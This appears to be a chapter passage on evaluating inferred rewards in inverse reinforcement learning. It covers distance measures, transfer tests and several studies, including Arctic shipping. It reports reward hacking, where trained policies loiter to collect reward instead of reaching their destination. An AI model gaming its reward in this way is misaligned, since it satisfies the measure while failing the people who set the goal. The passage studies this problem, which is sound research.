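Each V lists a policy's expected true return from every starting state, and V(inferred) is for the best policy under the inferred reward. The bars combine the differences into one number, for example by taking the largest. In the overtaking example, pulling out has a true return of 3 and staying has a true return of 1. If the expert always pulls out and the inferred reward favours staying, the error is 2.

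An error of zero doesn't show that the inferred reward is right. Any reward that favours pulling out has zero error on this road, whether the driver wants the open road or just likes changing lanes. A positive error doesn't always mean a loss. An expert who overtakes 80% of the time earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 on average, while a policy that always pulls out earns 3. The formula counts the 0.4 improvement as an error. Keeping the sign of the difference is better when experts are noisy.

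ILE also reflects how serious each mistake is, which the share of matching actions does not. In the sailing task described earlier, two methods matched the sailor's best action equally often, but one had an ILE of 0 and the other about 400.

### Why comparing weights fails

Comparing the true and inferred weights directly can be even more misleading. Suppose three simulated drivers have true weights on speed of 1, 2 and 3, and β values of 4, 1.5 and 2/3. A method that fixes β at 1 will multiply all of each driver's weights by that driver's true β, so it will infer speed weights of 4, 3 and 2. All three inferred rewards are equivalent to the true ones, but the correlation between true and inferred speed weights across drivers is −1.

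Shaping can have the same effect for a single driver. In the overtaking example, the original rewards (−1, 0, 8 and 2) and the shaped rewards (2, 0, −2 and −2) lead to identical behaviour, but their correlation is −0.76.

### How EPIC compares two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that ignores scale and shaping. Unlike ILE, it doesn't require training a policy, so a bad score can't come from a failure in that training. The calculation has three steps.

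1. Remove the shaping from each reward by replacing R(s,a,s′) with R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]. Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E for the average over the draws.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, the *coverage distribution*.
3. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

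The first step works because a potential that raises the reward for entering a state lowers the average reward for leaving it, and the two changes cancel. For example, a driver can be in one of two states, behind the lorry or on the open road, and she earns 2 whenever she ends a step on the open road. We set γ to 0.5 and add a potential of 10 to the open road.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after step 1 |
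|---|---|---|---|
| Behind to behind | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Behind to open | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Open to behind | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| Open to open | 2 | −3 | 1 |

For the shaped reward in the second row, the average reward for leaving the open road is −6.5, the average for leaving the lorry is 3.5 and the overall average is −1.5. The adjusted value is 7 + 0.5 × (−6.5) − 3.5 − 0.5 × (−1.5) = 1. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.57 before the adjustment and 1 after it, so their EPIC distance is 0.

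Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true return is lost by optimising the inferred reward, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions the optimal policies would make. The limit can be so loose that it rules nothing out. With ten states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and uniform coverage, it can be as high as 32,000 times the distance, in units of the reward's typical size. At a distance of 0.01, the limit is then 320 units, but no policy in such an environment could lose more than about 283.

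### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates the reward for moving between any two states in one step. For a driver, that includes jumping from behind a lorry to a point five kilometres ahead. EPIC includes such transitions deliberately, because a transition that is impossible now may become possible in a different environment. But real driving data contains no such jumps, so a neural network trained on it gives close to arbitrary outputs for them.

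Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that these arbitrary values can make EPIC useless for learned rewards. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of how the environment responds to actions. It replaces the adjustment in EPIC's first step with

E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

where S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ one that could follow s′. The last term can still pair two states that don't quite fit together, because S″ follows s′ and not S′, but they are at least close to each other. In simulated navigation with several agents and in a robot-arm task, DARD predicted how well trained policies would perform better than EPIC did. The disadvantage is that a DARD distance applies to one environment, and it is only as good as the model of that environment.

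### What STARC guarantees

EPIC and DARD treat some equivalent reward functions as different because they compare rewards one outcome at a time. Two reward functions are equivalent if they give each action the same average reward, even if they assign different rewards to its possible outcomes.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that remove this ambiguity as well. One version replaces each reward with

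E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where the average is over the outcomes that action a can have, and V is the expected return under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. It then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds the worst-case loss from above and below. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the inferred reward. The true return lost, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such switch, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC provides neither guarantee when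 loss is measured this way. The constants depend on the environment, so the distance alone doesn't determine how large the loss could be.

Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. The details of the formula mattered more than the choice between these methods. Keeping EPIC's first step but measuring size and distance by largest values instead of squares reduced the correlation to 0.052.

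Estimates of STARC distance from samples can also be very inaccurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. A random reward scored 1.38 and the exact opposite of the original reward scored 1.71, so the estimates ranked the three correctly despite their inaccurate values. Researchers who use sampled distances should include a shaped copy of the true reward to see what score a perfect answer would get.

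Even an exact distance is easy to misread. In the version that Skalse and Abate scaled to run from 0 to 1, only opposite rewards score 1, so unrelated rewards score lower. They state that nearly all pairs lie close to 0.5, although their formula gives 0.71 for rewards at right angles to each other. Either way, a distance of 0.6 doesn't show that two rewards are similar.

### Using the distances without a true reward

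All these distances compare an inferred reward with a second reward, but for human data the true reward is unknown. One of two workarounds that Gleave and colleagues suggest is to infer a stand-in reward from a very large human dataset and use it to judge methods that had less data. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, an inferred reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. But nobody can measure ε for people, and if the method that produced the stand-in assumes the wrong planner, more data won't make ε small.

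Their other suggestion is to compare rewards from different methods and put more trust in those that agree. This helps only to the extent that the methods make different mistakes. If ten methods all assume that drivers see every cyclist, they could agree closely but wrongly on how little a driver cares about cyclists.

### Game scores as an answer key

A computer game's score is a public goal, so researchers can compare an inferred reward with it. A simple check is to sum the inferred reward over each recorded game and correlate the totals with the scores. Gleave and colleagues use a measure of this kind as a baseline for EPIC, and point out that reward shaping can change it, as can the choice of recorded games.

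When an artificial player is trained only to maximize a game's score, that score is its whole goal, so an inferred reward can be checked against it. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) trained a program to play two games for points, gave an extended form of AIRL eight of its playthroughs, and measured how many points the resulting policy earned. In Catcher, where a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions did about as well as the expert. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the expert scored over 400 points and the AIRL policies only a few. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. Because the method trained the reward and policy together, these scores can't show whether the reward or the policy was at fault.

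Later methods used richer evidence than a handful of expert games. T-REX, which Gleave and colleagues describe, learns from demonstrations ranked from worse to better. Kim and colleagues applied AIRL to human players in their 2026 road-game study, but they also trained the policies on a hand-written reward for the outcome of each round. A policy's success by the game's own standard is therefore not independent evidence that the inferred reward is right.

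A game's score measures only part of what human players want. Some want to explore, keep a friend company or win with style. If a player's inferred reward doesn't match the score, either the method has failed or it has correctly found that the player wants something else. We can't tell which from the score alone.

### Motives in World of Warcraft

Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, made these other motives the subject of their study. They used three years of records from World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, which logged the locations of over 70,000 players every ten minutes. Drawing on an earlier survey of 30,000 players of online games, they defined five motives and a formula for each:

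- advancement, the player's speed in gaining levels compared with the average
- competition, the number of visits to areas for fighting other players
- relationship, the time spent in the current guild (a lasting group of players)
- teamwork, the number of recent visits to areas for group play
- escapism, a combination of session length and days played in a row

For each motive, they estimated how much of it every possible move would bring in the long run. They then searched for the mixture of motives under which the players' actual moves fell least short of the best available ones. The weights were 40% for advancement, 10% for competition, 21% for relationship, 16% for teamwork and 12% for escapism.

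They tested the mixture by predicting whether a player would stay in the same zone or move to a particular other one.

| Prediction method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five motives | 56.5% |
| All five, with small random changes to the weights | 52.5% |
| Large-margin Q-learning, another IRL method | 47.2% |
| Advancement only | 45.9% |
| Imitation with a support vector machine | 31.0% |
| All five, with a linear model instead of a deep network | 29.5% |

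The five-motive method's lead over advancement alone supports the idea that players want more than levels. Its lead over imitation is much weaker evidence for the reward, because the two methods used different kinds of model. Without its deep network, the five-motive method did slightly worse than imitation. Wang and colleagues also describe no held-out data and don't report how often players stayed where they were. Predicting that players will stay put may be a strong baseline at ten-minute intervals.

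The weights are hard to read as shares of motivation because they depend on the units. If we doubled all the numbers for time in a guild, halving the relationship weight would leave the reward unchanged. But once the weights were rescaled to add up to 100%, relationship's share would fall from 21% to 12%, and advancement's would rise to 45%. The fitting procedure also favours motives that barely change from one move to another, since a player can never fall far short on those.

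Wang and colleagues checked the inferred weights against what people already knew about the game. Guild members put more weight on relationships and teamwork than other players did, and priests, whose spells help their team, put more weight on relationships. The guild result is partly built in, because the method counts time spent in a guild and players outside a guild have none.

An expansion in November 2008, which raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, provided a more informative check. The weights on advancement and competition rose sharply around that time. Wang and colleagues treat this as a change in motivation, and show that the model responds to a known event. But players at level 70 could not advance before the expansion, however much they wanted to. An inferred reward that separated what players wanted from what they could do would have stayed the same for players whose wishes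 hadn't changed, so the rise may mean that the weights partly measure what the game allowed.

The study also assumes that every player pursues the five motives as well as possible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't distinguish a player who repeats solo quests for enjoyment from one who repeats them because they don't know a faster way to gain levels. Later work has relaxed the fixed list of motives. Hausladen and colleagues' model of public goods games, for example, infers the reward behind each intention from players' contributions.

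### Comparing rewards with questionnaires

Researchers can also check inferred rewards against evidence about the person from outside the task. In *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2024) gave 47 adults aged 18 to 33 a real-time highway driving game and an impulsivity questionnaire. Questionnaire scores correlated strongly with performance in the game but not with traditional laboratory tests of impulsivity. Using IRL, they found that impulsive players gave high rewards to irrational or risky situations.

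This result makes the inferred rewards more believable, since the questionnaire played no part in the driving. But it only weakly supports the reward model. The sample is small, and with 47 people an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.69. A neural network's reward can also be summarised in many ways, and a researcher who tried ten unrelated summaries would have a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result by luck.

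More importantly, the questionnaire correlated with performance independently of any inferred reward. Any quantity calculated from the same driving, such as the number of collisions, might therefore correlate with the questionnaire too. The reward's correlation with the questionnaire would support IRL only if the reward predicted the questionnaire better than simple driving statistics do.

Impulsivity may also reflect how people plan rather than what they value. A driver who cuts into a small gap in traffic may enjoy the risk, or may dislike crashes as much as anyone but fail to think two seconds ahead. If the method assumes that all drivers look equally far ahead, it will infer a taste for risk in either case, and that inferred taste will correlate with a questionnaire about acting without thinking. Such correlations can also be fragile. In Kim and colleagues' study, the correlation between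 foresight and anxiety nearly vanished when they trained part of the model for a different length of time.

Questionnaires have their own errors, and the simulator study *Personalizing driver safety interfaces via driver cognitive factors inference* notes that people's reports of their driving are not always reliable. Comparing groups with a known difference would avoid some of these errors. According to *Driving Simulation and AI Deepen Insights into Impulsivity*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, Lee and colleagues planned to test people with mental health conditions associated with impulsivity, and to look for brain activity that tracks the inferred reward.

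### Giving people a goal

In a more direct test, the experimenter would assign the goal, telling half the drivers in a simulator to arrive as early as possible and the other half to keep a passenger comfortable. An analyst who didn't know which instruction each driver had received would infer the driver's reward and use it to guess the instruction. With 40 drivers, 27 correct guesses would be significantly better than chance. But average speed might identify the groups just as well, so a convincing test would also check the size of the inferred trade-offs.

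Paying players makes it possible to check inferred rewards against a known goal. Suppose a game pays players by points, awarding 1 for each overtake and deducting 10 for a crash. A player who cares only about points would accept a crash in exchange for ten overtakes. A real player may also dislike crashing as much as losing 5 points and enjoy overtaking as much as gaining 1. For her, a crash is worth −15 points and an overtake is worth 2, so a correct method should infer that a crash is 7.5 times as bad as an overtake is good.

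| Session | Points per overtake | Points lost per crash | Overtakes that offset a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | (10 + 5) / (1 + 1) = 7.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | (20 + 5) / (1 + 1) = 12.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | (10 + 5) / (2 + 1) = 5 |

The researcher doesn't know the driver's private motives in advance, but can calculate them from the first two sessions and use them to predict a ratio of 5 for the third. If a method infers a different ratio, either the method is wrong or one of the test's assumptions is false. The test assumes that her private motives stay the same across sessions, that she values every point equally, and that she plans in the same way throughout. The last assumption may not hold, because doubling the penalty for a crash may make her look further ahead as well as drive more carefully.

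## Training a new policy on the inferred reward

Researchers can assign goals in a simulator, but most recordings come from people who chose their own. Researchers can still test a reward inferred from such recordings by training a new policy on that reward alone and looking at how the policy behaves. This *transfer test* has four steps.

1. Infer a reward from the training data and freeze it.
2. Set aside the policy that the method learned along with the reward.
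3. Train a new policy from random starting weights, using the frozen reward and no recordings.
4. Measure what the new policy does, either in the original environment or in one with different maps, traffic or physics.

The second step matters because methods such as AIRL train a reward and a policy together. The policy may drive well because of something it learned during training that the final reward doesn't contain.

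### Rewards in situations nobody recorded

One-step prediction evaluates a model only in situations that the recorded drivers encountered. A new policy starts by acting at random, so it will straddle lanes, stop on the motorway and steer towards the verge. The frozen reward has to rank these actions well enough to guide the policy towards sensible driving, although the recordings contain almost no information about them.

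Training also tends to lead the policy to situations where the inferred reward is too high. Suppose normal driving earns 2 per step, and the policy can reach 1,000 unrecorded situations whose true reward is 0. If the reward's errors there are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest will be about 3.2 on average. A policy that finds this situation and stays there earns more inferred reward than one that drives normally. Averaging five rewards with independent errors would reduce the largest error to about 1.4, so normal driving would again earn more.

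McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained new policies on inferred rewards in a simulated pair of rooms, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. They inferred the rewards from comparisons between short clips of behaviour, which a program labelled using the true reward. The clips rarely showed the outer room, and single neural networks sometimes assigned high rewards there by accident. Some new policies trained on these networks scored close to zero, even though the policies learned along with the rewards had done well. When they averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the one learned along with the reward.

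A second experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Giving the original policy more training between rounds of clip collection made it run better, but policies later trained from scratch on the frozen reward ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips by then showed mostly good running, so the reward gave little guidance to an untrained policy.

A learned reward can closely match the true reward on the training data yet follow a different rule. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a case where this happened in the original environment. In a modified environment, the learned reward would have rewarded an agent for moving to an object that destroys the goal.

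### What happens when a cloned policy becomes a reward

Behavioural cloning produces no reward to freeze. A researcher could use ln π(a|s) as the reward for each action, where π is the cloned policy, but a new policy trained on this reward would only copy the clone.

To see why, take the soft-optimal rule with β = 1, in its maximum causal entropy version. The value of a state is then

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,a))

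where the sum covers all available actions. If every next state has a value of 0, then Q(s,a) = ln π(a|s), and V(s) = ln Σ π(a|s) = ln 1 = 0. The values are therefore 0 everywhere, wherever the actions lead, and the new policy is exactly π. If the cloned driver overtakes 80% of the time, the new one will too, even if a barrier now forces her straight back behind the lorry.

Fu and colleagues show that adversarial IRL can learn this reward when the reward can take a separate value for each state-action pair. A reward that depends only on the state can't copy the policy in this way. When they trained new policies under very different dynamics, state-only rewards still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that didn't account for reward shaping failed.

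### The Arctic shipping study

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues applied the transfer test to human data. They used recordings of 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, from the July to October seasons of 2016 to 2024. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 6.9 km wide. A voyage ends at its destination or after 512 steps. Twenty features describe each situation, including sea ice, wind, the distance and bearing to the destination, and nine facts about the ship.

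They compared three main reward models on vessels that were absent from the training data:

- The *linear reward* is a weighted sum of the features, fitted by MaxEnt IRL and shared by all ships.
- *AIRL* replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, also shared by all ships.
- *PEMIRL* uses the same network as AIRL and adds eight numbers for each ship, inferred from three of its other voyages. These numbers are meant to capture preferences that the features don't show.

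Their main version of AIRL is closer to GAIL than to the method Fu and colleagues proposed, because its reward is the output of an ordinary classifier that distinguishes human from model behaviour. They tested the original method separately.

For the transfer test, they trained each new policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 200 rounds of 64 voyages. The score is the share of test voyages that reach the destination, averaged over the last 40 rounds. The test uses new ships and voyages but keeps the same sea and available moves, so it does not measure transfer to new dynamics.

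| | Log-likelihood per decision | Completeness | Destinations reached by new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | −1.90 | 0% | 8.9% |
| Linear reward | −1.76 | 13% | 17.5% |
| PEMIRL | −1.62 | 26% | 59.2% |
| AIRL | −1.49 | 38% | 59.1% |
| AIRL, original form | −1.43 | 44% | 80.9% |
| GAIL | −1.38 | 48% | 61.7% |
| PEMIRL, original program | −1.29 | 56% | 35.0% |
| Behavioural cloning | −1.26 | 59% | no reward |
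| Transformer | −0.93 | 90% | no reward |
| LSTM | −0.82 | 100% | no reward |

The completeness column uses uniform guessing as the naive model and the LSTM as the best available predictor.

The 30.3% improvement mentioned earlier, from the linear reward to AIRL, is a ratio of probabilities. Before rounding, the scores are −1.757 and −1.492, and exp(0.265) = 1.303. The average probability of the ships' actual moves rose from 17.3% to 22.5%, a gain of about five percentage points. By the same formula, the LSTM improves on the linear reward by about 156%.

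### Why the rankings reverse

The linear reward predicts single moves worst, but its routes are closest to the real ones, with a Hausdorff distance of 45.6 km. Those routes follow the right channel but never reach the destination. The Hausdorff distance does not reveal this failure because it ignores time. A ship that follows the recorded route and stops seven cells short scores about 48 km, whether it waits there for one step or for 400.

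AIRL predicts single moves better, but its generated routes are 12 to 14 times too long. A model that wanders until the 512-step limit on a voyage that should take 40 steps would produce a route about that long. AIRL's routes were still far worse, at 947 km, when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues generated them with the linear method's planner.

That planner may be part of the problem because it adds a bonus for randomness. When all seven moves are equally good, each extra step at sea adds ln 7 = 1.95 to the value of a route, while arriving adds nothing. The linear reward was fitted with this planner, so its weights could adjust to offset the bonus. AIRL learned its reward along with a policy whose bonus for randomness was a hundred times smaller, so its reward may be too weak to make arriving worthwhile under this planner.

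The transfer test produces another ranking. New policies trained on AIRL's reward reached 59.1% of destinations. When a policy was trained on the linear reward, the rate rose to 38.5% and then fell to 17.5% as the policy learned to loiter in cells with high rewards.

The policy loiters because it keeps collecting reward while it stays near the destination, whereas arriving ends the voyage and all further reward. If a cell near the destination gives a reward of 1 per step, staying there for 100 steps is worth about 63 at the study's discount factor of 0.99. Early in training, the policy heads for the high-reward area and sometimes reaches the destination by accident, but with more training it learns to avoid arriving. This is *reward hacking*, which means collecting a high reward through behaviour that the reward was not meant to encourage.

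The recordings contain little information about waiting because Vaidheeswaran and colleagues merged repeated cells when they prepared the data, so a ship that waited in one cell appears to have sailed straight on. The linear reward depends only on location and can't penalise waiting as such, whereas AIRL's reward can. This can't fully explain the difference in results, since the original form of AIRL also rewards only locations and its new policies reached 80.9% of destinations.

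#### When adding a constant changes the behaviour

Subtracting 2 from the reward for every step would make the loitering ship hurry to port. Adding or subtracting a constant is therefore harmless only when all available paths have the same number of steps. Recovering a reward "up to a constant" is less useful if the new task can end early.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues argue that the nine features describing the ship can't affect its moves under the linear reward. These features stay the same throughout a voyage, so they only add a constant to each step, which they claim cancels out. But a ship that arrives later collects the constant more often, so the constant does affect the choice between arriving and staying at sea. Their results fit this objection, since removing the nine features lowered the linear model's score from −1.757 to −1.896, barely better than guessing.

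#### Good rewards with poor policies

PEMIRL's original policy reached only 4.2% of destinations, fewer than random moves did, but new policies trained on its reward reached 59.2%. McKinney and colleagues found the opposite, that the original policies performed well but new policies trained on their rewards did not. Judging a reward by the policy learned along with it can therefore make the reward look worse or better than it is.

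The original PEMIRL program had the best log-likelihood of any model with a reward to test, but its reward transferred poorly. Its training also rewarded the policy directly for imitating the ships. Its good predictions came largely from this imitation, which is why its score is close to behavioural cloning's.

GAIL's result is the strongest reason not to treat the transfer test as proof that a method has recovered a motive. GAIL's classifier should be useless as a reward once training is complete, yet new policies trained on it reached 61.7% of destinations, about as many as with AIRL. This is probably because training stopped while the classifier could still tell real ships from the model. A policy trained on even an imperfect classifier can reach port if the classifier has learned that real ships get closer to their destinations.

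A hand-written reward for reducing the distance to the destination might do the same. The comparison doesn't include one, so the 59.1% result shows that AIRL's reward provides useful guidance, but not that it contains any information about ice, risk or fuel.

### Hidden preferences or a more flexible reward

As noted earlier, PEMIRL's advantage over the linear reward can't simply be credited to hidden preferences, because PEMIRL also uses a neural network. AIRL, the matched control, separates the two effects:

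- Replacing the linear reward with the network multiplies the average probability by 1.303.
- Adding the ship-specific numbers multiplies it by 0.880.
- Together, the changes multiply it by 1.303 × 0.880 = 1.147.

The whole gain came from the network, and the ship-specific numbers reduced it. These numbers didn't help in the transfer test either, where AIRL and PEMIRL tied.

PEMIRL did use the extra numbers. Changing them while keeping the situation and move fixed altered the reward about 60% as much as changing the situation and move. But the numbers mostly duplicated information about the ship that the model already had. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also found that voyages differed more between routes than between ships. Ships differed mainly in speed, which is not a choice in the model.

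In a further test, planned in advance, they removed the nine facts about the ship so that PEMIRL would have hidden information to infer. AIRL still predicted better, scoring −1.447 against PEMIRL's −1.573.

However, PEMIRL also failed to find hidden preferences in a simulation where they existed. The researchers gave each ship one of two habits of favouring certain compass directions. A model that knew each ship's habit could have improved on a shared policy by 0.133 nats per decision. PEMIRL scored −1.600 against AIRL's −1.480, and its ship-specific numbers identified the habits no better than chance. Although the simulation used only one training run and ten test ships, its result makes PEMIRL's failure on the real voyages weak evidence against hidden preferences. That failure is stronger evidence that gains attributed to such preferences in earlier comparisons with a linear reward may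 have come from a neural network.

### Transfer to new goals and new dynamics

Simulated experiments have changed the conditions more than the Arctic study did. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to reach targets in a small region and then tested it on targets spread over a wider one. Their method adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it copies the demonstrated actions more closely. Because the reward has to be useful while the policy is still exploring, it comes to guide the arm from positions that don't appear in the demonstrations.

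| Success rate | Slightly wider region | Much wider region |
|---|---|---|
| New policy on BC-IRL's reward | 100% | 76% |
| New policy on AIRL's reward | 96% | 34% |
| BC-IRL's original policy | 94% | 48% |
| AIRL's original policy | 89% | 38% |
| Behavioural cloning | 86% | 35% |
| GAIL | 88% | 37% |

In the much wider region, BC-IRL's reward was far more useful than its original policy, while AIRL's reward offered no advantage over behavioural cloning. Unlike the carried-over policies, the new policies had further training in the test conditions. A reward makes this extra training possible, but the training takes 5 million steps or more of simulated experience in a comparable navigation task, and a fair comparison of methods would need to count those steps.

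Changing the dynamics makes the test harder. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) created random environments with 20 states and five actions, whose effects varied between environments. Simulated experts followed the soft-optimal rule, and the IRL methods were given β, so the assumed planner matched the experts exactly. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss of true return.

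| Method | Training environments equally different | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Imitation across several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| IRL, ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, environments chosen for information | 2.9 | 12.6 |

(Losses are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.)

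Behavioural cloning beat IRL when the demonstrations came from only one environment, which is a serious problem for the common claim that rewards transfer better than policies. The reward had a separate value for every state and action, and demonstrations from one environment left many of those values undetermined. Demonstrations from several environments constrained them further.

Part of the improvement in the first column comes from the more varied demonstrations, since imitation also did much better with them. Comparing multi-environment IRL with single-environment cloning would falsely make the whole improvement appear to come from the reward.

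The best method chose each new environment by how much it would reveal about the parts of the reward that were still uncertain. When tested on mazes, it often picked ones with no path to the goal. The expert then moved at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. A driving researcher could similarly choose simulator roads that distinguish between competing explanations of a driver's behaviour, although a human driver might get bored and behave less informatively than a simulated expert.

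Villin and colleagues prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations. The other depends on aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but can't be inferred from behaviour in any training environment, so more demonstrations of the same kind don't change it.

### Distinguishing a bad reward from failed training

A new policy can fail because the reward favours the wrong behaviour or because training doesn't find the behaviour that the reward favours. Szot and colleagues encountered the second problem in a navigation task where four demonstrations led to a central goal. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. A policy starting between the arms of the X got no guidance from the reward, and after 5 million training steps it finished at an average distance of 0.53 from the goal.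 After 15 million steps the distance was 0.08, so the reward did favour the goal but made it hard to find.

One useful check compares returns under the *inferred* reward. Suppose the recorded drivers earn 50 on average.

| New policy's inferred return | New policy's driving | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Poor | Training failed to find behaviour that the reward rates highly |
| 90 | Poor | The reward rates poor driving above human driving |

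The second row describes reward hacking. In the first row, the reward could still be wrong, since better training might find a loophole that scores 90. A researcher should train longer, or with another algorithm, before trusting the reward. In a small environment, researchers can often avoid this problem by calculating the best policy exactly.

Potential shaping is another check because it can make a reward easier to learn from. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues added a shaping term to the reward from the original PEMIRL program, the share of destinations reached rose from 35% to 43%. If the shaping was applied correctly at the end of voyages, any real increase must come from easier training. But the results varied so much between seeds that the increase could be chance.

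With the unshaped reward, one seed reached 9.3% of destinations, so the other two must have averaged about 48%. Reporting only one seed would have been misleading. A careful study would repeat both reward inference and policy training, as McKinney and colleagues did in the HalfCheetah experiment when they inferred ten rewards for each setting and trained five new policies on each reward. If the five policies trained on one reward differ widely, policy training is unreliable. If they perform similarly but differ from those trained on another reward, reward inference is unreliable. The relevant sample size for comparing IRL methods is the number of inferred rewards, here ten per setting, because policies trained on the same reward share its errors.

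The result also depends on how long the policy is trained. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to correct faulty rewards, then trained policies on the corrected rewards with new seeds. These policies performed nearly optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but in glucose monitoring, much longer training made the policy worse. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair. This suits someone who needs a working policy, but in a test of the reward it could hide a flaw that a better optimiser would expose. Similarly, stopping the Arctic policy at its peak would have given the linear reward a score of 38.5% instead of 17.5%.

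Training a policy on a simple reward that is known to work also helps. If a policy trained with PPO on a well-designed hand-written reward reached only 60% of Arctic destinations, then 59.1% would be close to the best result possible with any inferred reward and that amount of training.

### Succeeding at a task and acting as people do

Most transfer tests measure whether the new policy succeeds at its task. In Lin, Beling and Cogill's *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (2014), agents played a simulated football game using rewards inferred with different amounts of prior knowledge. Agents whose rewards were inferred with the weakest prior assumptions had no chance of winning, and those whose rewards were inferred with the strongest did about as well as agents using the true reward. Winning was an appropriate measure because the researchers knew that the simulated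 players' goal was to win.

When the demonstrators are people, a more successful policy can be less similar to them. Suppose drivers slow from 20 to 12 metres per second when it snows. A new policy that arrives safely at 18 metres per second is more successful than one that slows to 12 but gets stuck behind a snowplough, though the second may describe people better. In the crossing game discussed earlier, AIRL's policy was a poor model of the players because it reached the other side far more often than they did.

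The Arctic transfer scores also measure success, so a ship that took an extra 200 km to arrive would count the same as one that sailed straight there. The scores therefore can't show whether the reward explains how captains trade distance against ice. In the examples shown, the new policies generated less direct routes than the real ones.

Only human data from the changed conditions can test that. A researcher would infer the reward from drives on dry roads, train a policy for snow without using any snow recordings, and then compare it with people driving in snow. All the earlier measures apply, including likelihood, speeds and braking rates.

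The comparison also needs two cloned policies. The first is cloned on dry roads and used unchanged in the snow, which shows how much the reward helps in adapting. The second is cloned from a separate set of snow recordings, which gives an idea of how predictable snow driving is. If the snow recordings had been used to tune the reward model, its predictions would no longer test transfer.

The Arctic study's test on later months is a mild version of this. AIRL's log-likelihood on that test was −1.47, against −1.91 for guessing. Conditions had changed somewhat, but the study split the data by date and didn't isolate unusual ice. Training on light-ice voyages and testing on heavy-ice ones would show more directly whether the reward can predict how ships adapt.

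### Predicting the response to a new toll

Economists use the same logic when they predict how people will respond to a change in the rules. A *structural model* specifies people's preferences, options and expectations, and an economist fits it to choices made under the existing rules. The economist then changes one part, such as the cost of sending a child to school, and predicts the new choices. The economist can test these predictions against the choices of families who receive a school subsidy, as long as those choices weren't used to fit the model.

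Some predictions of this kind are reliable even when the reward is ambiguous. In the earlier example of the driver behind the lorry, the original and shaped rewards both explain her overtaking rate of 80%. The researcher keeps the stored numbers when the road changes.

| Change | Prediction from original rewards | Prediction from shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| A toll that costs her 1 for pulling out | 67% | 67% |
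| The open road's reward doubles | 98% | 67% |
| A barrier forces her back behind the lorry | 33% | 80% |

The toll subtracts the same known amount from both versions of the reward, so they still differ only by shaping and lead to the same predictions. Researchers can therefore predict her response to the toll without knowing which version is right.

Doubling the open road's reward changes it from 8 to 16 in the original version but from −2 to −4 in the shaped one, so the original predicts more overtaking and the shaped version predicts less. With the barrier, the stored shaped rewards fail as they did earlier. Like a clone, they predict no change in her behaviour.

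In practice, it is hard to know that the toll lowers her reward by 1. A £2 toll can be converted into units of the inferred reward only if the recordings also show her trading money against something else. To value the school subsidy, an economist might use differences in the wages that children could earn by working, since wages and subsidies both change what a family gives up by choosing school.

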